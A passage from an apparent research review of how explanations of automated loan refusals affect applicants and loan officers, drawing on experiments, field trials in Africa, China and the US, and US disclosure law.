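Only the FCA experiment put people in the applicant's position and tested whether they caught mistakes in loan decisions. The trust column covers only trust in the automated system, not trust in the lender. A borrower might consider the algorithm accurate and still expect the lender to treat her badly if she fell behind on her payments.

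### Imaginary refusals and missing participants

The participants in these experiments did not need the loan. Real applicants have a stronger reason to read the letter closely, and they know their own finances far better than participants knew the invented profiles. But real applicants may also be upset, ashamed or worried about a bill, and skim the letter just to see whether they were refused. The FCA's participants could earn money by reading carefully, so they may have caught more errors than real applicants would.

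The test was also easier than real life, because participants only had to compare the lender's message with the correct details they had just read to find the false debt. A real applicant has to know or look up the correct details. Most people would recognise a debt that isn't theirs, but few could check a lender's figure for how much their income fluctuates.

Online panels leave out people who lack a device, an internet connection or enough practice with forms to complete paid surveys. The FCA's sample resembled the British population in age and ethnic background, but that doesn't make it representative of people who can't use an app or have trouble reading English. The study also didn't identify first-time borrowers. The closest group was its youngest, aged 18 to 24, who judged 77% of decisions correctly, the lowest share of any age group.

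All five of the FCA's applicants had credit files and credit cards, and every planted error concerned debts, late payments or income. For the engineer from Bangalore, five of the six rows in a data overview would have been blank, and the feature list might have had a single entry, saying that she had no credit history. That entry would be true, so she would have nothing to correct. A sixth scenario could have tested whether she would still challenge it and point to the ten years of card payments in India that the lender had ignored.

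## Experiments on what loan officers do with explanations

A lender may refer an applicant to a loan officer when its model has little information about them, as is common for people without a score. The officer sees the model's output and can overrule it. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, considers human judgement essential in ambiguous lending cases. For the engineer from Bangalore, the officer may be the only person at the lender who looks at her Indian bank statements.

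The explanation should help the loan officer judge whether an applicant's low score is justified. This works only if the officer reads the explanation and can recognise a bad reason, and experiments have found problems with both.

### Looking at the score but not the reasons

In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had people act as loan officers for a private US lender that was offering real $10,000 loans. Participants considered two unemployed borrowers, one rated low risk by an AI and the other high risk. They could follow the AI and favour the low-risk borrower, or overrule it and treat both alike. The registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), called for 2,500 participants recruited through the website Prolific. If a participant's response was selected in a draw, that person's answers alone would determine what the lender did.

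Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received $1 only if the borrower repaid, according to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper. Before deciding, participants could choose whether to see the AI's prediction and whether to see an explanation of it. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% looked at the prediction but only about 45% looked at the explanation.

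People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the prediction, but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The gap in avoidance was about 10 points when Chan drew attention to auditing the AI for fairness. It faded when he presented the explanation as purely financial, or when he replaced the borrowers' race and sex with an irrelevant detail (whether their phone number was odd or even). The paper's earlier abstract, reprinted in *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026), used the slightly stronger word "disappeared".

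Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. Someone who doesn't know that the AI penalised a borrower for her race can follow the profitable recommendation without feeling guilty. The control with phone numbers supports this interpretation, because people who just disliked reading would have avoided those explanations too. But the effect of pay is small compared with the roughly 55% who didn't look at the explanations at all, so lack of interest probably keeps more people from reading them than the wish to avoid guilt does.

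When the explanation showed that race and sex had raised a borrower's predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating the two borrowers equally. Altiorem also reports this as a 40.6% increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to 26%. Roughly three in four people still didn't move towards equal treatment after seeing this explanation. If 45% of officers open such an explanation and react as these participants did, the explanation will change about 3 decisions in 100.

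Chan also let participants cut the bonus of someone who had accepted a biased recommendation for personal gain. The average penalty was 13.3% of earnings, and penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and sex mattered. People seem quicker to condemn this ignorance in others than to avoid it themselves.

US lenders may not use race or sex to predict default, so real loan officers should rarely see explanations that openly cite either. They would have less reason to avoid the explanations, but they would also be less likely to be shocked into overruling the model.

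### Knowing something the model doesn't

In a second experiment, Chan removed the conflict between profit and fairness. An AI had labelled a loan high risk, and the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation that revealed whether the gap was the reason for the label. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

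After this news, the amount participants were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. The explanation should have become more valuable, because participants could learn only from it whether the gap had caused the high-risk label. If it had, they had grounds to discount the label; otherwise, the warning still applied. The amount rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan guided participants through this reasoning.

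An officer holding the engineer's Indian bank statements is in the same position. Ten years of card payments are a good answer to "no credit history" but not to "low balance", so he needs the explanation to find out which of these counted against the engineer. Chan's result suggests that many officers who had seen the statements would think they didn't need the explanation.

### Bias that works through a proxy

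Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether people who see an explanation can recognise bias in it. They recruited 369 people in the United States through Prolific and analysed the responses of 350, excluding those who failed more than one attention check. Each participant judged ten loan applications adapted from real ones on Prosper, then judged ten more while also seeing a model's prediction of whether each borrower would repay on time.

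The researchers deliberately trained a biased model. In each set of ten applicants, it predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women, an adverse impact ratio of 0.67. Some participants saw each applicant's sex. Others instead saw the applicant's university, which acted as a proxy for sex because some of the universities were women's colleges. About 60% of participants also saw a bar chart of how much each fact contributed to the prediction.

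Before the second set, the researchers told all participants that the model's approval rates failed the four-fifths rule. They also gave some of the participants who saw universities a chart showing which ones were associated with women. The table shows the statistically significant effects, and its university columns cover the participants who received both disclosures.

| | Sex shown: noticed unfairness | Sex shown: gap in approvals | University shown: noticed unfairness | University shown: gap in approvals |
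|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations alone | More | Wider | No change | Wider |
| Disclosures alone | No change | No change | More | No change |
| Disclosures added to explanations | No change | No change | More | Narrower |
| Both, compared with neither | More | No change | More | No change |

Explanations helped people notice the bias when the bars showed sex, but not when they showed a women's college. In both versions, people who saw explanations approved fewer women. Their comments suggest why. Some took the model's low rating of a college as a fact about the college, and wrote that the applicant hadn't gone to a good one. Even after the disclosure, one participant wrote, "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

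Telling people about the bias and the proxy led those with explanations to approve more women. But they ended up no fairer than people who had received neither explanations nor disclosures, so the disclosures mainly undid the harm the explanations had caused. Practice may also have contributed, because no group judged the second set without some disclosure.

It is debatable whether approving fewer women was a mistake. The researchers had assigned sexes to the borrowers so that women repaid late more often, and explanations made people's predictions more accurate. The result is better for a lender that cares only about defaults but worse for one that cares about equal approval rates. In every version, people working with the model still treated men and women more equally than the model did alone, which is a point in favour of human review.

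Some proxies for being an immigrant are easier to spot than a women's college is as a proxy for gender. Most officers would realize that regular transfers to the Philippines suggest an applicant is an immigrant. Fewer would connect "short time at current address" with immigration, and "no credit file" looks like an ordinary financial reason even though recent immigrants are especially likely to lack a file.

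### Explanations that change the lender's beliefs

An explanation can also influence an officer's later decisions. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021), in *Expl(AI)ned*, studied this with 607 people who played a lending game for money. An investor could keep 10 units or lend them to a stranger. Investors who lent got back 20 units if the stranger repaid and nothing otherwise. They saw ten traits of each borrower, such as patience, competitiveness and whether the borrower had siblings. The borrowers were real people who had already decided whether to repay.

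Participants first judged 10 borrowers without AI, then 20 others with an AI's prediction, and finally the first 10 again without it. Half of the participants saw LIME explanations beside the predictions. The table, based on the published version (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023), gives the share of decisions in which participants chose the option that earned the most money.

| | Alone, before | With the AI | Alone, after |
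|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Prediction and explanation | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

People who saw explanations overruled the AI more often than those who didn't (27.8% compared with 22.6%) and made worse decisions. Most of the decline involved very competitive borrowers, whom participants had distrusted from the start. The explanations confirmed that competitiveness counted against repayment. Participants then refused many of these borrowers even when the AI, which considered all ten traits, predicted that they would repay. They overruled 46.5% of these predictions, compared with 21.2% among people without explanations. A lender that counts overrides as proof of independent review would have given a higher rating to the group that made worse decisions.

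The extra distrust of competitive borrowers continued after the AI was gone, but corrections did not last as well. The explanations also showed that agreeableness, which participants had relied on most, hardly mattered. Participants relied on it less while they could see the explanations, then went back to relying on it as before. Bauer and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes.

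The 2021 version also reported that explanations made people count being male more heavily against a borrower. The published version does not interpret that result, because only one of the two groups had given sex significant weight at the start. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that explanations entrench gender stereotypes, although the mechanism is plausible.

If the mechanism holds in lending, officers who review newcomers' applications are especially exposed to it, because they would repeatedly see "no credit file" near the top of the explanations. An officer who already considers immigrants risky could become more convinced of it, and could apply that belief to cases where no model is involved.

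Explanations made people agree with the model more in Goyal's experiment and less in Bauer's. But in both experiments, people became stricter with applicants when the explanation counted against them.

### Later tests with professionals

For the published version, Bauer and colleagues added an experiment in which 153 property professionals estimated asking prices for German flats. Those who saw explanations changed their estimates of the value of a feature such as a balcony by an average of €299 per square metre, compared with €165 for those who saw only predictions. They also moved closer to an explanation when it matched their existing beliefs. Expertise evidently didn't stop the explanations from influencing them, although they were pricing flats rather than judging borrowers.

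*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test with bankers. The European Commission researchers recruited 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, half from banking and half from human resources. Each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. The bankers' pay depended on how much an applicant they had chosen gave back in a lending game.

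Some participants had no AI, some had an AI that did not use sex or nationality, and others had one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned that relying on the one that used sex and nationality could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a grade for each characteristic, so a minus sign beside "Female" or "Italian" was easy to see.

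The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, despite its visible bias and a plain warning. They had favoured women without an AI, but favoured men with the discriminatory one. The fair AI reduced bias by sex but not by nationality, which is discouraging for immigrants. Every participant with an AI saw the grades, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped or hurt.

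Thirteen of the professionals also joined interviews and workshops. They put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, which fits Chan's finding about pay. They also asked for better guidance on when to overrule an AI.

Wright (2026) reports a similar concern from outside lending in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. In a study of 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals, AI systems that explained their reasoning could lead to worse decisions than those that only made a recommendation. Chan's finding that people avoid explanations is newer and apparently has not yet been replicated.

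### Getting reviewers to look

Lenders can address avoidance by showing the reasons on the same screen as the score, which removes the option to decline the explanation that people had in Chan's main experiment. Describing the explanation as financial also removed most of the extra avoidance, but an officer who expects only financial reasons may not be looking for discrimination.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a field experiment in real lending, described in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. This seems to conflict with Chan's result that attention to fairness auditing made avoidance slightly worse. One possible reason is that Chan's participants could skip the audit and stood to lose money if they acted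 on what it revealed. An officer who has to write down why she agreed with the model gains little by avoiding that information. A trial comparing optional and compulsory audits could test this.

For newcomers' applications, the lender could print a warning about known proxies beside the explanation, as Goyal and colleagues did with the colleges. At the invented lender, the warning could state that more than half the weight on foreign phone contacts came from their link with being an immigrant. The form could also ask what information the officer has that the model lacks, and whether it addresses the model's main reason against the loan, the step Chan's participants missed.

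Changing how officers are paid is harder. A flat salary would remove the incentive to avoid explanations, but it would also remove a reason to judge risk carefully. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2026) examines loan officers at a small-business lender who decide whether to follow an AI's recommendations. They added more to profits when they gathered and used soft information (knowledge that isn't in the standard data), and less when they were tired or distrusted algorithms. Judging officers on both the number and the quality of their loans made soft information more valuable, but it also made fatigue and distrust more harmful.

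### How well online participants represent loan officers

The studies by Chan and by Goyal, and Bauer's lending game, all recruited people from Prolific, who didn't have to prove any lending qualifications or answer to a supervisor. A trained officer should know that sex is an unlawful reason for refusal and may recognise more proxies. She also has far more than a dollar at stake when a loan goes bad, and other files waiting. Training should therefore make her better at reading explanations, but pay and workload could make her less likely to open them, and the experiments can't show which effect is larger.

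Real bankers may also be better at deciding when to intervene. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment at a large European savings bank, gave a banker the final say over an AI's investment advice. The results contradicted fears that people would overrule AI inefficiently. Unlike a loan applicant who has been refused, however, an investment customer can choose to ignore the advice.

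Players in the lending games had no repayment record to consult and had to judge strangers by their other characteristics. In that respect, the games resemble decisions about newcomers more closely than most loan data do. But the players couldn't phone the borrower or ask for a foreign bank statement, which is much of what a human reviewer can do for someone with no credit file.

Su et al. (2025), in *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, registered a larger trial with real loan officers that was due to finish in September 2026. In it, a bank gives an AI assistant to a random group of its officers and not to the rest. Among other things, the trial tests whether officers follow the assistant when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. To isolate the effect of explanations, a bank would also have to give some officers the assistant's recommendations without its reasons.

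## Surveys and field trials with low-income borrowers

No published trial appears to have given low-income applicants different explanations for a real lender's refusal and then tracked what they did. It is therefore unknown whether explanations change these borrowers' trust or outcomes. The related evidence comes from small surveys of refused borrowers, trials that gave borrowers other kinds of information, and trials that gave loans to people a lender would normally have refused.

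Like the FCA's experiment, the closest randomised tests used participants who weren't seeking a real loan. *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (2021) reports a test in which 800 members of a consumer panel judged credit decisions in June 2020. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) describes a similar scenario, in which participants imagined asking a bank for €1,500 over 26 months and being refused by an algorithm that used six facts. One was that the same bank had approved an earlier loan, so the imaginary applicant wasn't new to credit.

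### What refused borrowers ask for

The Center for Financial Inclusion, a research centre at the non-profit Accion, surveyed 30 digital borrowers in Rwanda. Lenders had refused 16 of them at some point. Ten of the 16 recalled an explanation, and six of those ten were dissatisfied with it. Some remembered only a basic message such as "Your credit limit is zero."

Ten people are too few to show how common dissatisfaction is. The six who recalled no explanation may have received one and forgotten it. An annoying message is also probably easier to remember than a helpful one, and people may complain more freely to a consumer-protection group than to a lender.

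When asked to describe an acceptable explanation, the borrowers called for more detail and more contact. A 52-year-old woman said that a lender had refused her because she had repaid late while seriously ill in hospital. She knew the reason, but it bothered her that nobody had phoned, because she could have told them about her illness. A 38-year-old woman pointed out that lenders call to chase late payments, so they could also call about a refusal.

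The first woman wanted to give the lender information rather than receive it, so a better-worded text message would not have satisfied her. Both women spoke of repaying late, which a first-time borrower cannot have done. A newcomer might use the same phone call to mention rent receipts or a loan repaid abroad.

The design agency Parallel showed a lending app to people in Varanasi, India, including nurses and a fruit seller. According to Parallel's *Can language increase explainability?*, 90% were unhappy about being refused but valued the reasons, and 80% accepted an offer of a smaller loan. Parallel gives no sample size, but every percentage it reports is a multiple of ten, as it would be in a test with ten people. One nurse said she had already suspected the reason she was given, that her income was too low for a loan of that size over 60 months. The smaller loan probably mattered more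 to her than the explanation.

In the United States, the behavioural-design non-profit ideas42 interviewed customers on low to moderate incomes who were eligible for small loans but often didn't apply. Caetano, Rosica and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Applications for Small Dollar Loans*, report that some distrusted banks and others were unsure whether they would qualify. They suggest publishing the criteria in advance, for example that someone with deposits of at least $500 a month for three months is likely to be approved for $1,000. An explanation at that stage could reach people who never apply and so never receive a refusal letter. The suggestions are based on interviews, and the guide doesn't test them.

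Demand for explanations extends beyond poor countries and poor borrowers. *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK* (2025) reports that members of the British public want a right to an explanation when a lender turns them down. But surveys of this kind can't establish whether people gain anything from the explanations they want.

### Telling borrowers what happens to their record

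One sentence in a text message can change how people repay. *What If borrowers were Informed about Credit Reporting?* (Liao, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments run in April 2017 with Quant Group, a Chinese online platform that matched borrowers with lenders. Some of the platform's lenders reported repayments to the central bank's credit registry and others didn't, and first-time customers might not know whether theirs did. All the loans in the experiments came from one lender that did report.

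In the first experiment, 1,464 new customers who had already taken a loan got a text confirming the transfer. For 332 of them, chosen at random, the text added that the lender would report their repayment or default to the registry. About 10% of borrowers defaulted overall, and the default rate was 5.9 percentage points lower among those 332 than among the others.

In the second experiment, the warning came earlier, before applicants decided whether to borrow. Of 2,631 newly approved applicants, 1,189 received it with their approval message. They were 3.3 percentage points more likely to take the loan and 3.7 percentage points less likely to default.

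Liao and colleagues suggest that the warning attracted borrowers because a public record lets good customers go to other lenders. In their account, a lender who alone knows that a customer repays can overcharge her, because its competitors can't tell her from a bad risk. Because defaults fell by a similar amount in both experiments, they also conclude that the warning didn't change what kind of person borrowed. With groups of this size, however, only a fairly large difference between the experiments would have been detectable.

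The registry covered only about a quarter of China's population, so many of these customers probably had no formal credit file, although the platform had its own score for them. The experiments show that borrowers act on information about how lenders will judge them later. But all of these customers had been approved, and the finding doesn't carry over directly to refused applicants, who have no loan to repay. It would be most useful in a letter that offers a newcomer a smaller loan and tells her that repaying it will build a credit record.

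That sentence also has to be true. Liao and colleagues note that lenders on the platform who did not report used very similar language about reporting, so a borrower who believed them would have worked to build a record that no bank would see.

Showing people their own score has a smaller effect. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, ran a trial with more than 400,000 US student-loan borrowers, some of whom received messages that their score was available to view. Those borrowers paid late less often and their scores rose slightly. In a follow-up survey, they were also less likely to overestimate their score. Student loans normally appear in credit files, so these borrowers had credit histories, whereas people without a history have no score to view. A score alone also doesn't explain how it was reached. The trial suggests that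 correcting overconfidence can help a little, which gives some support for telling applicants where they stand.

### When better understanding led to more defaults

Borrowers in Malawi could get a loan by mobile phone at 10% interest for 15 days. Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2023) found that most didn't know the terms, repaid late and paid substantial late fees. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group short phone lessons about the loans. The lessons used recorded voice menus, and the trial covered 26,467 people, according to *Digital Credit Literacy Campaign in Malawi*, a summary by the research network J-PAL.

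The lessons taught people more about the loans but did not make them more likely to repay on time. People also borrowed slightly more, and the share who ever defaulted went up. J-PAL reports in its summary that repayment improved slightly, which conflicts with the 2023 paper unless J-PAL counts people who repaid late as having repaid.

Understanding the product apparently made people more comfortable using it. When people take more loans, the share who ever default can rise even if no one becomes more careless. If each loan has a 10% chance of default, someone who takes two loans instead of one has a 19% chance of ever defaulting.

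No other large trial has come as close to testing whether clearer information leaves digital borrowers better off. The loan required a mobile-money account but no credit file, so the participants are also more relevant to newcomers to credit than American students are. The lessons covered the terms of a loan, not the reasons for a refusal, but they improved participants' knowledge without leaving them better off, which is a good reason not to assume that applicants who understand more will also do better.

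### Revealing the scoring rule in Nairobi

Lenders often say they can't explain their scoring because applicants would game it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured how serious this problem is. They gave 1,557 adults in Nairobi a phone app that recorded their calls, texts and app use, as digital lenders' apps do. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so the app paid weekly rewards instead. One week, participants could earn up to KSh1,000 (about $10) if the app predicted from their phone use that they had a high income.

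Some participants learned only that. Others also saw the formula, along with sliders that calculated the payment for any number of calls and texts.

Before this stage, the researchers had paid people for single behaviours, to find out how easily each one changes. In their model, someone who would normally do something x₀ times a week, and who earns β cents each time, will do it

x* = x₀ + β/c

times, where c measures how quickly the extra effort becomes a burden. The estimated c was 0.03 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls. A reward of one cent per action would therefore produce about 33 extra texts but only two extra calls.

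A standard model gives weight to whatever predicted income before people had a reason to fake it, and doesn't account for how they will respond to those weights. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) describes an alternative that sets weights on the assumption that people will respond to them. According to the paper's online appendix, the standard rule deducted about 0.5 shillings for each text sent, while the alternative deducted only 0.1, plus a similar amount for texts sent in the evening. The reward for each call, which is harder to fake, differed much less, at 0.66 shillings under the standard rule and 0.53 under the alternative.

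Revealing the formula made the standard rule perform 23% worse and the alternative rule 9.3% worse. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight reported losses of 17% and 6% in an earlier version of the paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2018), which they revised in 2023. The exact size of the loss is uncertain in both versions, but revealing the formula does hurt performance, and a lender can reduce the loss by more than half through its choice of weights.

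In the earlier version, participants who saw the formula made about 14 more calls a week than usual and sent 17 fewer texts, and the formula rewarded both changes. Those who knew only the goal made about five fewer calls and sent 12 more texts. Most of these differences could be due to chance, but the pattern is plausible because people who don't know a rule still try to satisfy it and often guess wrong. The Center for Financial Inclusion describes an imagined mother in Kampala who activates her mobile wallet before applying because she has heard that it helps, and is refused anyway. Real borrowers hold similar theories. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for larger loans was among the top five reasons for keeping money in a mobile account.

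Keeping lending rules secret doesn't stop determined cheats either. In a case the researchers cite, a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's undisclosed rules, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

The 23% probably overstates what a lender would lose by sending refusal letters. Participants saw every weight in the formula, whereas a letter gives only the main reasons for one decision. The rules were also weak to begin with, because phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income. The researchers required participants to have a smartphone and be able to travel to a centre in Nairobi, but not to lack a credit history. Many had probably borrowed before, since 27% of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding at about that time.

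The experiment points to a trade-off for applicants with no credit file, because lenders rely on phone data most for these applicants and phone data are the easiest to fake. Sending fewer texts changes only an applicant's score, whereas no longer overdrawing her account may also make her a safer borrower. Disclosure also favours people who are good with phones. The researchers estimated that gaming the rule was twice as easy for someone near the top of the range in ability to do so as for someone near the bottom.

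People in the researchers' focus groups had trouble with decimals, so the app offered "3 Ksh per 10 text messages sent" instead of 0.3 shillings per message. Anyone who writes refusal letters could do the same.

### What happened when a lender ignored the score

An explanation can lead to a loan only if the lender changes its decision, so the explanation's value depends on what the loan would do for the applicant. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) tested the effects of loans from a digital lender in Nigeria. Between August 2019 and February 2020, the lender set aside 46,937 new applicants. It approved half of them regardless of credit score, unless it suspected fraud, and applied its usual cut-off to the rest.

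About three months later, the researchers interviewed 1,618 applicants by phone. Automatic approval had raised well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, mostly through fewer symptoms of depression. In the published version, *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025) attribute the gain to people the lender would otherwise have refused. They found no significant change in income, spending, resilience to shocks or women's economic power, and could rule out large effects in either direction.

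That is a large improvement in mood for such small loans. The average first loan was about $15, with monthly interest of $2 to $3. The interviews reached only 3.4% of the applicants in the trial. Everyone interviewed had replied to a text message, and people in serious trouble with the lender may have been less willing to reply. Three months is also too short to see what happens to someone who keeps borrowing at 15% to 22% a month.

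Applicants needed a smartphone and a bank account but no credit history, so the trial comes closer to studying the credit invisible than most do. The sample doesn't represent the poorest Nigerians, as three-quarters were men and most had at least secondary schooling. The lender gave no explanations as part of the trial, but the results show that refusing people because of a score can deprive them of a loan that would help them, at least for a while. An explanation that merely persuaded such people to accept the refusal would not have helped them.

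A Kenyan study of the lender Tala, which also approved at random some applicants its model would have rejected, found larger effects. According to The Standard's *Digital loans challenge credit norms, boost income*, borrowers were nearly 24% more likely to have work than rejected applicants and reported higher incomes. Borrowers may have overstated these gains, because people who hope for another loan have a reason to tell a lender that they are doing well.

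Being approved for a loan can also harm borrowers. In the Nigerian sample, 23% of borrowers defaulted at least once, and the lender then barred them from borrowing again. Yet 86% called the terms fair and 94% didn't regret borrowing. Some of these satisfied borrowers must have defaulted or nearly done so, so a borrower's satisfaction is poor evidence that they were right to trust the lender.

### Testing the advice to build a credit history

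The natural advice for someone refused a loan for "insufficient credit history" is to build one. In the United States, credit unions and online firms sell credit-builder loans for this purpose. The customer pays first and gets the money afterwards. St. Louis Community Credit Union put $600 in a locked account, and the customer paid about $54 a month for a year, with each payment releasing $50. The credit union reported every payment to the credit bureaus as if the loan were an ordinary one.

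Burke, Jamison and colleagues (2022), in *Credit building or credit crumbling?*, tested whether this works. They recruited 1,531 members who were interested in such a loan and randomly told some of them to take an online course first. Hardly anyone took the course, but the extra step deterred people from opening a loan. Within 18 months, 30% of those who could sign up directly had opened one, compared with 12% of those told to take the course. The researchers then compared the two groups' credit files.

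On average, the loan affected neither whether people had a credit score nor how high it was. But six months after the start, it had raised scores by 15 points among the third of members with the least instalment debt and lowered them by 17 among the third with the most. *The Impact of a Credit-Building Loan Product on Credit Scores*, a summary by Innovations for Poverty Action, a non-profit that helped run the trial, gives similar figures at 12 months, a rise of 13 points and a fall of 15.

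The members with more debt fell behind on their other loans, apparently because they could not afford an extra $54 a month for the credit-builder loan. This happened even though $50 of each payment was returned to them immediately. About 40% of those who opened a credit-builder loan were more than 30 days late on it at least once, and a late payment stays on a US credit file for seven years.

The direction of these effects is more credible than their size. The 15- and 17-point differences seem to be between everyone in the two groups, but the extra step changed the decision for only about 18 people in 100. If those people account for the whole difference, each must have gained or lost more than 80 points, which is hard to believe for such a small loan.

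Nearly 20% of the members had no score at the start, so this trial included the people the advice is meant for. But the finding that the loan didn't help people get a score is weaker than it sounds, because even if every additional loan had given a score to a member who lacked one, the share of all members with a score would have risen by less than four percentage points.

The trial is the best available test of what happens when people act on a typical explanation. "You have too little credit history" may be accurate, but trying to build credit may still harm someone who is already repaying a car loan. Lenders should check what else an applicant owes before recommending credit-building. The advice looks reasonable for someone with no debts, such as an engineer who recently immigrated and has a steady salary.

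### When trust is warranted

A borrower's trust is warranted when the lender's decisions are sound, its terms are what it says they are, and it treats people decently when they fall behind. Trust that she would withdraw if she knew the facts is unwarranted. The Chinese borrowers who believed what a non-reporting lender told them about credit records had unwarranted trust, as would a St. Louis credit union member with a car loan who believed the credit union's product would raise her score.

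Most studies record only how much people trust a lender, and treat more trust as better. *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* instead considers an explanation of an ethically flawed decision successful if readers find the decision unfair, distrust it, criticise it and want to challenge it.

To combine the two ideas, a researcher can ask an independent reviewer to check a sample of refusals, then compare applicants' trust in the lender after sound refusals with their trust after refusals that contained an error. The ratings below are invented and are out of 5.

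| | Trust after a sound refusal | Trust after a faulty refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard notice | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Friendly explanation | 3.6 | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| Specific explanation | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

The friendly explanation produces the most trust, but it produces as much for bad decisions as for good ones. Average trust with the specific explanation depends on how many refusals are faulty, and could easily be lower. The specific explanation is still better because it lets applicants tell when the lender has made a mistake.

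### A trial that would settle the question

The participants should be low-income applicants whom a real lender has just refused, including enough credit-invisible, unscored and thin-file people to analyse each group separately. The researchers should also record whether each newcomer is an immigrant or a first-time borrower. The lender would then randomly assign each participant to one of four responses.

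| Group | What the applicant receives |
|---|---|
| Standard notice | The reason the lender already gives, such as "insufficient credit history" |
| Specific reasons | The facts that counted most against her, including the missing file, and the source of each |
| Reasons and a way forward | The same, plus a realistic change that the lender promises to honour for six months |
| Reasons, a way forward and a call | The same, plus a call from an officer who can correct data and accept other evidence |

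The fourth group tests what the Rwandan borrowers asked for. The promise in the third matters because the lender could otherwise update its model and again refuse applicants who had followed its honest advice. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default* describes a precedent for such an offer. A digital lender in sub-Saharan Africa told some borrowers who were 90 to 150 days overdue that they could borrow again if they repaid. Those borrowers had a bad credit record rather than none, but the message was in effect a counterfactual explanation with a guarantee.

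The researchers should follow everyone for about two years through lenders' and credit bureaus' records, because too many people drop out of phone surveys. They would count new applications to any lender, appeals, successful appeals, approvals, repayment, and late payments on other debts. A short survey, given by voice to people who don't read easily, would measure trust after sound and faulty refusals so that the two can be compared. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Digital Interventions to Address Post-Contract Harassment and Over-Indebtedness Fears Among Women Entrepreneurs* describes a Kenyan trial of a lesson on borrowers' legal rights that already measures both trust and actual borrowing.

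The researchers should count repayments and defaults among everyone they assigned to each kind of explanation. The default rate among only those who eventually got a loan would be misleading, because each explanation may bring a different set of people back. Suppose that of 1,000 people who got the standard notice, 100 later borrow and 90 repay, while of 1,000 who were told how they could qualify, 160 borrow and 130 repay. The second group then has 40 more people who borrowed and repaid, and 20 more who defaulted. If the extra loans went mainly to people who had learned to appear creditworthy without becoming better able to repay, the extra defaults would outnumber the extra repayments.

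The trial would need about 1,800 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in later approvals from 10% to 13%. Successful appeals are rarer, so detecting a rise from 0.4% to 0.8% of refusals would take about 5,800 people per group, or some 23,000 in all. The trials in Malawi and Nigeria were both larger than that, so a digital lender could recruit enough refused applicants within months.

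Gossip is a bigger difficulty, because a woman who receives specific reasons may tell her neighbours what the lender looks for. People in the standard group would then learn it too, and the explanations would seem to make less difference than they do. The researchers could give everyone in a town the same kind of response and randomise between towns. This would require more participants, but it would also show how far the advice spreads and whether the lender's model still works after it has spread.

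## What the law makes lenders explain, and the cases brought

Until someone runs such a trial, the contents of most refusal letters will depend on what the law requires. US lenders have had to give refused applicants specific reasons since the 1970s. EU law gives applicants wider rights, including human review, but the EU's top court only recently decided what a credit-scoring company must tell them.

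### The American duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating by race, religion, national origin, sex, age and certain other traits. A lender that refuses a completed application must notify the applicant within 30 days, and must either give its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, the CFPB's rules under the Act, requires the lender to state its principal reasons specifically. Saying that she missed the minimum score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards is not specific enough.

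Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that uses a scoring model must disclose any factor that was a principal reason for its decision, even if the factor's connection with repayment is unclear to the applicant. If a single fact triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact. The commentary discourages giving more than four reasons.

The commentary also describes two ways to choose the reasons. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who only just passed. US law therefore allows some of the variation in reasons that comes from the choice of comparison group. The commentary doesn't mention comparing the applicant with others who have no credit file, which would probably help a newcomer most.

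The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is an acceptable reason, even though she has to guess that hers was too short. The lender doesn't have to tell her what would change the decision or let her speak to a person.

### When "no credit file" is the wrong reason

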